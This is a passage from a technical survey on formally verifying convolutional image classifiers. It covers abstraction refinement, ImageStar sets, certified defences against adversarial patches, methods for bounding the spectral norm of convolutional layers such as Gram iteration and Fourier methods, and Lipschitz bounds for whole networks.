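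For example, let h₁ = x and h₂ = x with x in [−1, 1], and let the output be y = h₁ − h₂, which is always 0. After cutting h₂, y can be anywhere in [−2, 2], which is enough to prove y < 5. But if the solver is asked to prove y < 1, it can return x = 1 and h₂ = −1, which gives y = 2. The original network gives y = 0 for x = 1, so this counterexample is spurious.

CNN-Abs tests each counterexample by running the original network on its input image. If the counterexample is spurious, CNN-Abs reconnects some of the cut neurons, restores the deleted neurons that feed them, and calls the solver again. In the worst case it restores the entire original network, so the final answer is always correct if the solver is sound and complete.

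Because convolutions are local, reconnecting one neuron in the restoring step brings back only its receptive field, which widens layer by layer like a dependence set. In a dense network, it would bring back all the earlier layers at once.

CNN-Abs restores the neurons with the highest scores first. Ostrovsky and colleagues tried five scoring rules and a random order, and the choice made little difference. The best rule scored each neuron by its average value on test images of the same class.

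CNN-Abs was tested with the solver Marabou on three MNIST networks of 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, using ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.03 and a one-hour limit. On the queries that Marabou solved both with and without it, CNN-Abs reduced the average running time by 15.7% and the median by 24.6%. It also solved 13% more queries. Each query covered only one rival class, the one with the second-highest score, so a full robustness proof would take more work.

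The gain came from robust images, including 61 queries on which Marabou alone timed out. On images with a real counterexample, the two versions performed about the same. The smaller network can never rule out a real counterexample, and CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network before finding one.

A later framework, CoVeNN, also divides the work to save memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes how CoVeNN generates a sequence of smaller verification problems and refines the assumptions that connect them.

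### Sets of images as a centre and generators

Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, keep the full network but describe the set of allowed images compactly. An ImageStar is the set of all images

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, with Cα ≤ d.

Here c is the centre image, the v_i are generator images, and the linear constraints Cα ≤ d limit the weights α. If only one pixel can change, one generator is enough, with a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere.

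A convolution with kernel W and bias b turns this set into

(W∗c + b) + α₁(W∗v₁) + … + α_m(W∗v_m).

The verifier applies the convolution to the centre with the bias and to each generator without it. The constraints on α stay the same, and the result is exact. Average pooling, batch normalisation and dense layers work the same way.

Take a row of five pixels, the kernel (1, 2, −1) and a bias of −1. The second pixel can change by an amount α in [−2, 2].

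| | Before the convolution | After the convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (4, 3, 2, 0, 1) | (7, 6, 0) |
| Generator | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |

The three outputs are 7 + 2α, 6 + α and 0. The third doesn't vary because its window misses the second pixel.

Max pooling over the first two outputs is harder because either can be the larger. An exact analysis splits the set into two ImageStars, one with α ≥ −1, where the maximum is the first output, 7 + 2α, and one with α ≤ −1, where it is the second, 6 + α. Each 2×2 window can have up to four candidates for the maximum, so a single-channel pooled layer of only 12×12 positions could produce up to 4^144 sets.

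The approximate analysis keeps a single set and adds a variable β for the maximum, with β ≥ 7 + 2α, β ≥ 6 + α and β ≤ 11. At α = −2 the true maximum is 4, but β can still be as high as 11. DeepPoly uses the same constant upper bound, and the tighter pooling bounds described earlier would fit into the same constraints.

ReLU layers can also be handled exactly or approximately. The exact method splits the set at every unstable neuron, while the approximate method adds a variable bounded above by the usual line and below by both z and 0. Keeping both lower bounds gives tighter results than DeepPoly, but finding each neuron's range then requires linear programs. Tran and colleagues estimate that doing this for every value in a 224×224×32 layer would take about ten hours at 0.01 seconds per program. They therefore compute rough ranges first and solve linear programs only where these don't settle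 whether a neuron is stable.

On a medium-sized MNIST network, the approximate method proved 88 of 100 images robust, compared with 38 for DeepPoly's method as reimplemented in the same tool. The attack could darken only the brightest pixels, about 25 per image.

### What the VGG results cover

Tran and colleagues also verified VGG16 and VGG19, two large ImageNet classifiers, on 20 pictures of bell peppers. For each picture, they took the difference between the original and an adversarial image, then added 96% to 98% of it to the original. Within each input set, that percentage could vary only by δ, which was at most 0.0000002 of the full difference. Each set was therefore a very short line segment with one generator rather than a ball around the picture.

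The approximate method proved 85% of these sets robust on VGG16 and 95% to 100% on VGG19, the same percentages as DeepPoly's method. In a separate test on one picture, the exact method showed that VGG19 classified some images as a strawberry at 98% of the attack, while the approximate method was inconclusive.

These results show that ImageStars can pass through a very large network when very little varies. Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set affects performance most. If 100 neurons split in VGG19's first ReLU layer, storing the generators for the next layer takes about 2.4 gigabytes.

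NNV, the tool in which ImageStars first appeared, still uses them. According to VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*, version 2.0 added relaxed methods that are faster but less precise, and version 3.0 extended the sets to video and other three-dimensional data. Ladner and colleagues list NNV among the entrants in the 2026 competition. *StarV*, a newer tool by Tran, Choi and colleagues, also uses ImageStars.

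*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for the current version of NNV. On a small residual MNIST network, NNV verified all 25 test images at every ℓ∞ radius up to 8/255. Its time per image rose from 6 seconds at 1/255 to 35 seconds at 8/255, while MathWorks' implementation of DeepPoly verified the same images in about 10 seconds at every radius. On OVAL21, a set of 30 convolutional problems from an earlier competition, NNV found ten counterexamples but proved no property. It verified seven of ten four-frame MNIST videos at radii up to 3/255.

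NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for the other methods. It tests sampled inputs and might, for example, report with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the same distribution stay within the computed set. This is not a certified bound, because some allowed inputs may fall outside the set.

### How far a patch can reach

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes only a few pixels, but can change them by any amount. In the usual model of this attack, the attacker can replace one patch of p×p pixels anywhere in the image.

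Suppose each neuron in a network's final feature map has a receptive field r pixels wide, and neighbouring receptive fields start s pixels apart. In one dimension, neuron i reads the pixels from s·i to s·i + r − 1. A patch covering pixels a to a + p − 1 touches this window only if s·i lies between a − r + 1 and a + p − 1. That range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, so at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

of them are multiples of s. This is the greatest number of positions per side that the patch can affect. For p = 5, r = 17 and s = 8, it is ⌈21/8⌉ = 3, so the patch reaches at most 3×3 positions. The limit doesn't depend on the weights or on what the patch looks like.

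This helps little in an ordinary network, where the receptive field can be larger than the image. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of a typical 224-pixel input. BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50, replaces many 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which reduces the receptive field to 33, 17 or 9 pixels, depending on the version. BagNet-17, the 17-pixel version, has a 26×26 feature map. A 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of the image and can affect at most 6×6 positions in that map, or about 5%.

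### Certificates from clipping

BagNet computes a score for each class at every position and averages these local scores. One very large local score can dominate the average, so limiting the number of affected positions isn't enough for a certificate. Clipped BagNet therefore applies tanh(0.05u − 1) to each score u, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

At each position it reaches, the patch can then at worst push the correct class to −1 and a rival to 1. If it reaches k positions, the rival can outscore the correct class by at most 2k across them. The prediction is therefore certain to stay correct if the correct class leads every rival by more than 2k in total over the other positions. The verifier must check this for every possible patch location.

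*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) presents BagCert, which turns each local score into 0 or 1. If the patch affects k positions, it can give a rival class a lead of at most k votes there, so the correct class must lead by more than k votes across the unaffected positions.

Suppose the correct class leads by five votes in total, and by one vote across the three positions a patch can reach. It then leads by four elsewhere, so it still wins if the patch turns all three votes against it. A simpler test ignores where the votes are and requires a total lead of more than six, twice the number of positions the patch can reach, so it cannot certify this prediction. Using the exact positions raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9% to 22.9% without changing the network. For rectangular patches, precomputed sums give the totals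 for all patch positions at once, which let BagCert certify 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 43 seconds.

### Certificates from masking

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) removes suspicious scores instead of limiting them. It first sets negative local scores to zero. For each class, it then removes the window with the highest total score and adds up the remaining scores. The window is as large as the area a patch can affect.

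Raising a wrong class's scores does not help the attack. Let t be that class's total outside the affected window and e its total inside. PatchGuard removes the highest-scoring window, whose total is at least e, so at most t remains. For the correct class, the worst case is that the patch sets every score it reaches to zero and PatchGuard then removes another window from the remaining scores.

In a row of six positions with a window two positions wide, suppose the correct class has scores (4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 4) and its rival has (1, 2, 0, 1, 3, 1). If the patch affects the third and fourth positions, the rival's remaining score is at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7. The correct class has (4, 5, 0, 0, 4, 4) left, and removing its highest-scoring window, 4 + 5, leaves 8, which is still higher than the rival's score. The gap is wider for the other four possible windows, so the prediction is certified.

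The table compares certified accuracies. The interval method bounds the network's outputs separately for every patch position.

| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered images | CIFAR-10, certified for 5×5 patches | ImageNet, certified for 2% patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 47.8% | 30.8% | too expensive |
| Clipped BagNet | 84.2% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 83.9% | 47.3% | 26.0% |
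| BagCert | 86% | 60% | 22.9% |

Masking accounts for only part of the gap between Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard, because Xiang and colleagues also trained their network to improve its certificate. BagCert, too, is trained directly for a certified margin.

A certificate covers only the patch shapes included in the calculation. BagCert certified at least 40% of CIFAR-10 images against rectangular patches of any shape with an area of 24 pixels. A competing method, which classifies the image from one vertical strip at a time, did well against square patches but certified almost no images against patches of 24×1 pixels.

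### The cost of a small receptive field

A network that processes an image only in small pieces misses larger patterns, which lowers its accuracy. Xiang and colleagues report that BagNet classifies 56.5% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10 (85.4% against 97.0%) and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet (95.9% against 99.6%). PatchGuard's masking lowers accuracy by at most about another two and a half percentage points.

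Making the receptive field as small as possible doesn't give the best certificate either. These are PatchGuard's results on ImageNette for patches covering 2% of the image:

| Receptive field | Affected positions per side | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 8 | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| 17 pixels | 6 | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 9 pixels | 5 | 91.8% | 82.8% |

Going from 17 to 9 pixels saves only one position per side but loses over three points of ordinary accuracy.

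Many newer defences avoid this drawback by masking the input image instead of the feature map. They run the classifier on many copies of the image, each with different parts covered, with masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. This works with any classifier, including those with large receptive fields, but requires many runs per image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies the idea to images with several labels, and *CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026) also build on masking.

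Certifying only that a system will detect an attack is easier than certifying the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 82.0% certified accuracy for detection on ImageNet, with a square patch covering 1% of the image. That figure isn't comparable with PatchGuard's 32.3% for the same patch size, because PatchGuard guarantees the correct label.

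*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) verifies existing networks without checking each patch position separately. The method divides the image into groups of pixels and lets the attacker change k groups, each by at most ε in Euclidean length. The relaxation requires only that the lengths of the changes, summed over all groups, total at most kε. This covers every allowed attack with a single semidefinite program.

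On a small dense MNIST network trained against attacks, the new method verified 91% of images, while the best existing method verified 70%. The existing methods faced a harder task because they had to cover changes to the whole image. On a larger network with ordinary training, though, CROWN verified 84% and the new method 69%. The new method doesn't use receptive fields, and its groups don't overlap, so the guarantee for k = 1 doesn't cover a 2×2 patch that straddles four groups.

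### When every pixel may change

Patch certificates weaken quickly as the patch grows. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that PatchGuard's certified accuracy dropped to zero for 96-pixel patches on 224-pixel images. With BagNet-17, such a patch affects up to 14 of the 26 feature-map positions along each side. If every pixel can change, even slightly, the patch is the whole image and no unaffected positions remain to outweigh the affected ones.

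ImageStars have the same problem with their generators. An ℓ∞ ball around a 224×224 colour image needs one generator for each of its 150,528 pixel values. Storing these generators in full at eight bytes per number takes about 181 gigabytes, even before the first layer is processed.

CNN-Abs still works in this case because it removes neurons based on their connections, not on which pixels change. But larger perturbations widen the ranges of the removed neurons, which makes spurious counterexamples more likely. On two of the three networks, at a radius of 0.03, CNN-Abs solved more queries than Marabou alone, but only by taking more total time.

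A small receptive field still limits how many pixel values each local score depends on, which is 17·17·3 = 867 in BagNet-17. A verifier could bound each score separately and add up the results, but neighbouring windows overlap because they start only eight pixels apart. The same pixel could then be bright in the bound for one window and dark in the bound for the next, which makes the total bound loose.

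## Computing the norm of one convolutional layer

If every pixel can change slightly, a Lipschitz bound can limit the total effect without tracking each pixel separately. The product bound described earlier does this, but it requires the spectral norm of every convolution.

Each computed norm has to be an upper bound on the true norm. If a program underestimates one layer's norm by 20%, the certified radius comes out 25% too large and the certificate can be false. Overestimates are safe, but they multiply across layers, so overestimating the norm by 30% in each of 18 layers makes the product more than 100 times too large.

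### The size of the full matrix

A layer's spectral norm is the largest singular value of its matrix. Standard software can compute singular values directly, but a convolutional layer's matrix can be too large for this. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, give the example of the first layer of ResNet18 on a 224×224 colour image. The layer has only 9,408 weights, but its matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. Storing it at four bytes per entry takes about 483 gigabytes.

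Computing the singular values is also slow for smaller layers. In *LFA applied to CNNs*, van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025) needed over 400 seconds for a layer with 16 channels on a 32×32 image. The largest matrix they could decompose this way was for a 64×64 image.

### The norm of the reshaped kernel

A common shortcut is to reshape the kernel into a matrix, with each row holding the weights for one output channel, and compute that matrix's norm. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) calls this matrix the window map, because it maps one window of the input to the output at one position. The layer's norm, by contrast, depends on how the layer acts on the whole image, where windows overlap and one pixel affects several outputs.

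Take the kernel (1, 1) on three pixels without padding. The reshaped kernel is the single row (1, 1), with norm √2 ≈ 1.414. The layer's matrix is

```
1  1  0
0  1  1
```

and its norm is √3 ≈ 1.732. The input (1, 2, 1), for example, has length √6 and gives the output (3, 3), which has length √18. A certificate based on √2 would overstate the radius by 22%. On longer rows of pixels, the layer's norm approaches 2.

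Any error in the shortcut underestimates the layer's norm, which is unsafe for verification. The reshaped kernel is a block of the full matrix whenever at least one window lies inside the image, and a block's norm cannot exceed that of the whole matrix.

A factor of √(hw) repairs it for an h×w kernel with stride 1. Let T be the reshaped kernel and xᵢ the part of the image in window i. The output at position i is T xᵢ, so the whole output y satisfies

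‖y‖² = Σ‖T xᵢ‖² ≤ ‖T‖² Σ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ ‖T‖² · hw · ‖x‖²,

because no pixel appears in more than hw windows. For the kernel (1, 1), the repaired bound is √2 · √2 = 2.

Singla and Feizi tighten this by reshaping the kernel into four matrices, placing its height h and width w each in either the rows or the columns. They prove that √(hw) times the norm of any of these matrices is an upper bound for circular padding, and take the smallest. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (Yi, 2020) shows that bounds of this type also hold for zero padding.

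For the first layer of ResNet18, the usual reshaped norm is about 4.1, but the layer's norm at stride 1 is 15.92. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) still approximates a layer's norm by the norm of its kernel. The approximation may be enough to estimate sensitivity, but it cannot support a certificate.

### One small matrix per frequency

Shift invariance gives the exact norm if the layer uses circular padding, where a window that runs off the right edge continues at the left. The pixels then form a ring. With one channel and n pixels, the layer computes

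y_j = Σ_t w_t x_{j+t},

where positions wrap around. Suppose the input is the wave x_j = e^{iθj}, with an angle θ = 2πu/n for some whole number u, so that the wave fits the ring. Then

y_j = (Σ_t w_t e^{iθt}) · x_j.

The layer multiplies each of the n waves by a number. The waves are orthogonal and every input is a weighted sum of them, so the layer's norm is the largest absolute value among these n numbers.

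With several channels, a wave can have a different amplitude in each channel. The number becomes a small matrix,

P(θ) = Σ_t W_t e^{iθt},

where W_t holds the weights at kernel position t, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's norm is the largest norm of P(θ) over all n angles. An n×n image needs one angle for each direction, and therefore n² small matrices.

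*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) proves this result and implements it in two lines of NumPy, one for a Fourier transform of the kernel and one for the singular values of all the small matrices. The channel axes must come last, so PyTorch kernels, which store them first, must be transposed. For c input and c output channels, the method takes on the order of n²c²(c + log n) operations, compared with n⁶c³ for the full matrix. A layer with 64 channels on a 32×32 image needs 1,024 matrices of size 64×64 instead of one with 65,536 rows and columns. For real weights, the angles θ and −θ give the same singular values, so about half of these matrices are enough.

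van Betteray and colleagues compute P(θ) directly from the sum instead of using a fast Fourier transform, which removes the log n term. The practical gain is small: 2.30 seconds against 2.51 for a 256×256 image with 16 channels. At 16,384×16,384 their version is 1.44 times faster, but about nine tenths of the time saved comes from a better memory layout for the later step.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that for a single channel with positive weights and circular padding, the norm equals the sum of the weights. This case is a useful test of the code, which should return 2 for the kernel (1, 1).

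*Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) describes layers whose trainable parameters are Fourier coefficients, so computing the exact norm takes almost no extra computation.

### The padding trap

Most image classifiers pad with zeros, and for them the circular norm can be too small. The kernel (1, −1) on three pixels shows this:

| Layer | Spectral norm |
|---|---|
| No padding, two outputs | 1.732 |
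| Circular padding, three outputs | 1.732 |
| One zero at the end, three outputs | 1.802 |
| A zero at each end, four outputs | 1.848 |

When padded with one zero at the end, the input (1, −2, 2) gives (3, −4, 2). The Euclidean length grows from 3 to 5.385, a factor of 1.795, which already exceeds the circular norm.

This happens because only certain waves fit a ring of three pixels. For this kernel, the multiplier at angle θ has absolute value 2|sin(θ/2)|, which is largest at 180°, where the input alternates between 1 and −1. A ring of three pixels allows only 0°, 120° and 240°, so it excludes 180°.

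The same thing happens in trained networks. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) lists one ResNet18 layer with a circular norm of 4.39 and an estimated zero-padding norm of 4.41. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so 4.39 is not a valid upper bound for that layer. The gap is usually larger on small images. Van Betteray and colleagues found clear differences between the circular and zero-padding singular values at 4×4, which disappeared by 32×32. The late layers of a classifier therefore need the most care, because their feature maps are the smallest.

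Yi proves that a zero-padded layer's norm is at most the maximum of ‖P(θ)‖ over all angles, including those that fit no ring of the given size. This maximum is 2 for the kernel (1, −1), and it is a sound bound for images of every size. Yi also proves that the average gap between circular and zero-padded singular values shrinks as the image grows, but a small average gap does not guarantee that the largest circular singular value is an upper bound on the zero-padded layer's norm.

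Finding the maximum over a continuous range of angles is awkward when P(θ) is a large matrix, but a slightly larger ring avoids the problem. For a k×k kernel, we pad the n×n image with zeros to make a ring of N ≥ n + k − 1 pixels in each direction, so that no window can touch opposite edges of the image. The zero-padded layer's matrix is then a block of the circular layer's matrix on the larger ring, so its norm is at most the circular layer's norm. For (1, −1) on three pixels, N = 4 includes the angle 180° and gives a bound of 2. For a 3×3 kernel on a 32×32 image, the larger ring needs 1,156 small matrices instead of 1,024.

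If a layer has no padding, the image does not need to be enlarged. All the layer's windows lie inside the image, so its matrix is already a submatrix of the circular convolution's matrix.

### Gram iteration

The Fourier method still needs the norm of every small matrix. Computing all their singular values is slow, and only the largest one matters.

The standard shortcut is power iteration, which starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's conjugate transpose, rescales the result and repeats. For a convolution, the two multiplications can be done as an ordinary and a transposed convolution, so the program never builds the matrix. But the estimate is how much the matrix stretches one particular vector, which can never exceed the norm. If the program stops early, it therefore has only a lower bound on the norm, which is not enough for certification.

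Gram iteration, introduced by Delattre and colleagues, approaches the norm from above. Start with G₁ = G and repeatedly form

G_{t+1} = G_t* G_t,

where * is the conjugate transpose. Each step squares the singular values. The Frobenius norm ‖G_t‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Taking the matching root gives

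‖G_t‖_F^(1/2^(t−1)) = (Σ σᵢ^(2^t))^(1/2^t) ≥ σ₁,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of G. The bound holds at every step because the sum always contains σ₁ itself. As the exponent grows, the largest term dominates and the bound approaches σ₁.

The table shows both methods applied to the 3×3 matrix of the kernel (1, −1), with the input padded by one zero at the end. The matrix has norm 1.8019. Power iteration starts from (0, 0, 1).

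| Step | Gram iteration | Power iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2361 | 1.4142 |
| 2 | 1.8988 | 1.6733 |
| 3 | 1.8135 | 1.7661 |
| 4 | 1.8022 | 1.7933 |
| 5 | 1.8019 | 1.7999 |

Delattre and colleagues found the same pattern on random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices. Power iteration was on average 3.3% too low after 10 steps and 0.14% too low after 100. Gram iteration was 0.0007% too high after 10 steps. Those 10 steps took 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds for 100 power steps and 1.5 seconds for a full decomposition.

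The entries grow so fast that they soon overflow. The program therefore divides them by the Frobenius norm at each step, adds up the logarithms of these factors and restores the scale at the end. Without that last correction, the result is no longer an upper bound.

Convergence is nearly quadratic if σ₁ is strictly larger than the second singular value. If the two are equal, the error only halves at each step, as the 2023 paper proves. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, claim quadratic convergence without this exception, but the 2×2 identity matrix is a counterexample, with successive bounds of 1.414, 1.189, 1.091 and 1.044. Orthogonal layers are designed to have equal singular values, so they need a few extra steps. With r singular values, the bound at step t is at most r^(1/2^t) times the norm. For 64 channels,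 it is at most 6.7% too high at the sixth step and 0.4% at the tenth.

For very large images, even one small matrix per frequency can be too many. The 2024 paper bounds the maximum over all angles from a coarser N×N grid by multiplying the largest Gram bound on the grid by

(1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t).

The paper sets α = 2^t⌊k/2⌋/N, which is half the value given by the sampling theorem it cites. The theorem uses twice the degree of the sampled trigonometric polynomial, divided by N. That degree is 2^t⌊k/2⌋, so the safe value is α = 2^(t+1)⌊k/2⌋/N, which must be below 1. With a 3×3 kernel, t = 5 and N = 128, α is 1/2 and the correction adds 2.2%. For a 224×224 image, this grid has about a third as many matrices as the enlarged ring.

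Another version in the 2024 paper needs no frequencies. It convolves the kernel with itself across the channels, with enough padding to keep every term, then repeats this with the result. After t steps, it sums the absolute values for each channel and takes the 2^t-th root of the largest sum. For the kernel (1, −1), the first step gives (−1, 2, −1), whose absolute values sum to 4, so the bound is √4 = 2. The second gives (1, −4, 6, −4, 1), whose absolute values sum to 16, and the fourth root is again 2. The calculation doesn't use the image size, so the bound is sound for every size, but it stays at 2 on three pixels, where the true norm is 1.802. The kernel's width also nearly doubles with each step, from 3 to 5, 9, 17 and 33, so memory use grows.

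### A bound from the kernel tensor

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) improves on the bounds from reshaped kernels with a calculation that still doesn't depend on image size. The method keeps the kernel as a four-dimensional array and multiplies it by four unit vectors, one each for its output channels, input channels, height h and width w. The largest absolute value this product can take is the kernel's tensor norm, and √(hw) times the tensor norm is an upper bound on the layer's norm.

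The proof uses P(θ) again. The wave factors along the kernel's height form a vector of Euclidean norm √h, and those along its width form one of norm √w. Letting these be any vectors with the same norms can only raise the maximum. Reshaping the kernel into a matrix can loosen the bound further because it merges several of the unit vectors into one less restricted vector. The tensor bound is therefore never looser than Singla and Feizi's.

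The theorem requires the tensor norm, which Grishina and colleagues compute with a version of power iteration. This method again approaches the norm from below and can stop at a local maximum, so they recommend several random starts. The vectors must be complex-valued, and the paper includes an example where real vectors give a value below the layer's norm. The result is very useful in training, but a finite run doesn't certify that it is a valid bound.

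Singla and Feizi's bound has a similar problem if power iteration computes the norms of the reshaped matrices. Delattre and colleagues obtained 2.03 this way for a 1×1 layer of ResNet18 whose norm is 2.05. This is easy to fix, because Gram iteration or a full decomposition also works on the reshaped matrices.

### Results on ResNet18

The table compares the methods on 3×3 layers of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, all with stride 1. The Toeplitz bound is a closed formula by Araujo and colleagues (2021) that allows for zero padding. Delattre and colleagues report all the columns except the tensor bound, which comes from Grishina and colleagues.

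| Layer | Power iteration, zero padding | Gram iteration, circular | Tensor bound | Four reshapings | Toeplitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 channels, 1st | 6.00 | 6.00 | 8.56 | 9.32 | 17.59 |
| 64 channels, 4th | 3.82 | 3.82 | 4.04 | 5.40 | 13.74 |
| 128 channels, 2nd | 4.41 | 4.39 | 5.46 | 6.78 | 21.93 |
| 256 channels, 2nd | 6.35 | 6.36 | 6.43 | 7.57 | 30.07 |
| 512 channels, 2nd | 17.5 | 17.60 | 17.95 | 18.37 | 59.04 |
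| 512 channels, 3rd | 7.43 | 7.48 | 7.52 | 7.60 | 57.33 |

Gram iteration is the most accurate, but circular padding gives too small a value for the layer in the third row. On a GPU, Gram iteration took 1 to 1.5 milliseconds per layer. The four reshapings took about 26 milliseconds, 100 steps of power iteration took half a second to a second, and the full decomposition of every frequency matrix took 3 to 9 seconds.

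The Toeplitz bound took at most 4 milliseconds to compute but was far too large here. Delattre and colleagues note that it is precise only for layers with a single input or output channel.

The tensor bound looks tighter on random kernels than on trained ones. It was at most 4.4% above the reference value on random 3×3 kernels, but it is 43% too large on the first layer in the table. The four reshapings gave values that were 65% to 73% too large on random 3×3 kernels and about 2.6 times too large on random 7×7 kernels.

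The tensor bound's main advantage is in training. Because the weights change little between steps, one iteration from the previous vectors is enough to update the estimate, while Gram iteration has to start again. In tests by Grishina and colleagues on CIFAR-100, penalising the tensor bound raised the time per epoch from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds. The Toeplitz bound raised it to 242.5 seconds, and Gram iteration and the Fourier method ran out of memory. Delattre and colleagues did train a ResNet18 with Gram iteration on CIFAR-10, which took 31.9 seconds per epoch, compared with 11.4 without a penalty.

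### Stride

A layer with stride s computes only every s-th output of the same layer with stride 1. Its matrix is the stride-1 matrix with rows removed, as *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* points out, so any upper bound on the stride-1 norm also holds for the strided layer, but it can be very loose. The first layer of ResNet18 has norm 15.92 at stride 1 but only 8.2 at its actual stride of 2. For the network's three 3×3 layers with stride 2, ignoring the stride overstates the norm by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

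*Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reported that no practical algorithm could compute all the singular values of a strided convolution, and used power iteration to estimate the largest and smallest. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) extended the Fourier formula to strided convolutions.

The method regroups the pixels. With stride 2 and the kernel (a, b, c), an output is

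y_j = a·x_{2j} + b·x_{2j+1} + c·x_{2j+2}.

A one-dimensional stride-2 convolution with kernel (a, b, c) becomes an ordinary stride-1 convolution if the even and odd pixels are split into two channels, with kernel (a, c) on the even channel and (b, 0) on the odd one. In two dimensions, the same regrouping for stride s turns each input channel into s² channels and shrinks a k×k kernel to ⌈k/s⌉×⌈k/s⌉. Regrouping doesn't change the Euclidean length of the input, so the layer's norm is the same and every method above applies.

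The factor √(hw) also shrinks, to √(⌈h/s⌉⌈w/s⌉), because each pixel now appears in fewer windows. For the first layer of ResNet18, the factor falls from 7 to 4. The usual reshaped kernel then gives about 16.5 instead of 28.9, and the tensor bound is 14.91. Both are still well above 8.2, so the frequency matrices are worth computing for this layer.

### Which method to use

For a certificate on a trained network, the safest general choice is Gram iteration on the frequency matrices:

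1. Fold in any batch normalisation that directly follows the convolution.
2. Choose the ring. Circular padding requires N = n. Zero padding requires N ≥ n + k − 1, and no padding requires N ≥ n. With stride s, round N up to a multiple of s in the last two cases and regroup the pixels.
3. Compute the frequency matrices and run about ten steps of Gram iteration on each. The largest result, rounded up slightly to allow for floating-point error, is the bound.
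4. Run power iteration with the layer's real padding and stride. Its result must not exceed the bound, and the gap between the two limits how loose the bound can be.

If the image is too large for this, one can use a coarser grid with the corrected factor. A 1×1 convolution needs only the norm of its channel matrix, which is exact for stride 1. During training, the tensor bound is a good default because it adds little time, but a certificate for the finished network requires a new calculation with one of the guaranteed methods.

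## Lipschitz bounds for a whole convolutional network

The product of the layers' norms allows for the worst case, in which every layer receives exactly the input it stretches most. Two small convolutions show how loose the resulting bound can be. Take a ring of pixels whose length is a multiple of four, and let

z_j = x_j + x_{j+1}, h_j = ReLU(z_j), y_j = h_j − h_{j+1}.

The first kernel, (1, 1), doubles a uniform image and maps one that alternates between 1 and −1 to zero. The second kernel, (1, −1), does the reverse. Each layer has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is 2. The error compounds with depth, and for ten such pairs in a row, the product is 4^10 while the true constant is at most 2^10. The bound is then at least 1,024 times too large.

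### Using the slope of the ReLU

Let Δz be the change in a neuron's pre-activation between two inputs, and Δh the change in its output. The norm product uses only |Δh| ≤ |Δz|, which would also allow the output to fall when z rises. A ReLU never does this. Its slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1, which means that

Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

LipLT, a method from 2023, uses this fact without solving an optimisation problem. It writes ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2, so a network with one hidden layer and no biases becomes

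y = ½W₂W₁x + ½W₂|W₁x|.

The absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1, so L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. In the example, W₂W₁ is a convolution with kernel (1, 0, −1) and norm 2. The bound is therefore ½·2 + ½·4 = 3.

For a deeper network, let m_k be a bound on the Lipschitz constant from the input to the pre-activations of layer k. Then m₁ = ‖W₁‖, and repeating the substitution gives

m_k = ‖W_k⋯W₁‖/2^(k−1) + Σ_{j<k} ‖W_k⋯W_{j+1}‖·m_j/2^(k−j).

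The fractions add up to 1, so the result never exceeds the product of the norms. A network with k linear layers needs k(k + 1)/2 norms. With circular padding and stride 1, each norm is no harder to compute than that of a single layer, because the frequency matrix of consecutive convolutions is the product of their individual matrices P(θ).

### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which combines the slope conditions of all neurons in one semidefinite program. It gives each neuron i a multiplier T_i ≥ 0 and places these on the diagonal of a matrix T. For one hidden layer, it looks for the smallest L² for which some T satisfies

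```
[ −L²·I        W₁ᵀT         ]
[  T·W₁    −2T + W₂ᵀW₂      ]  ⪯ 0
```

The sign ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Multiplying it from both sides by the vector (Δx, Δh) gives

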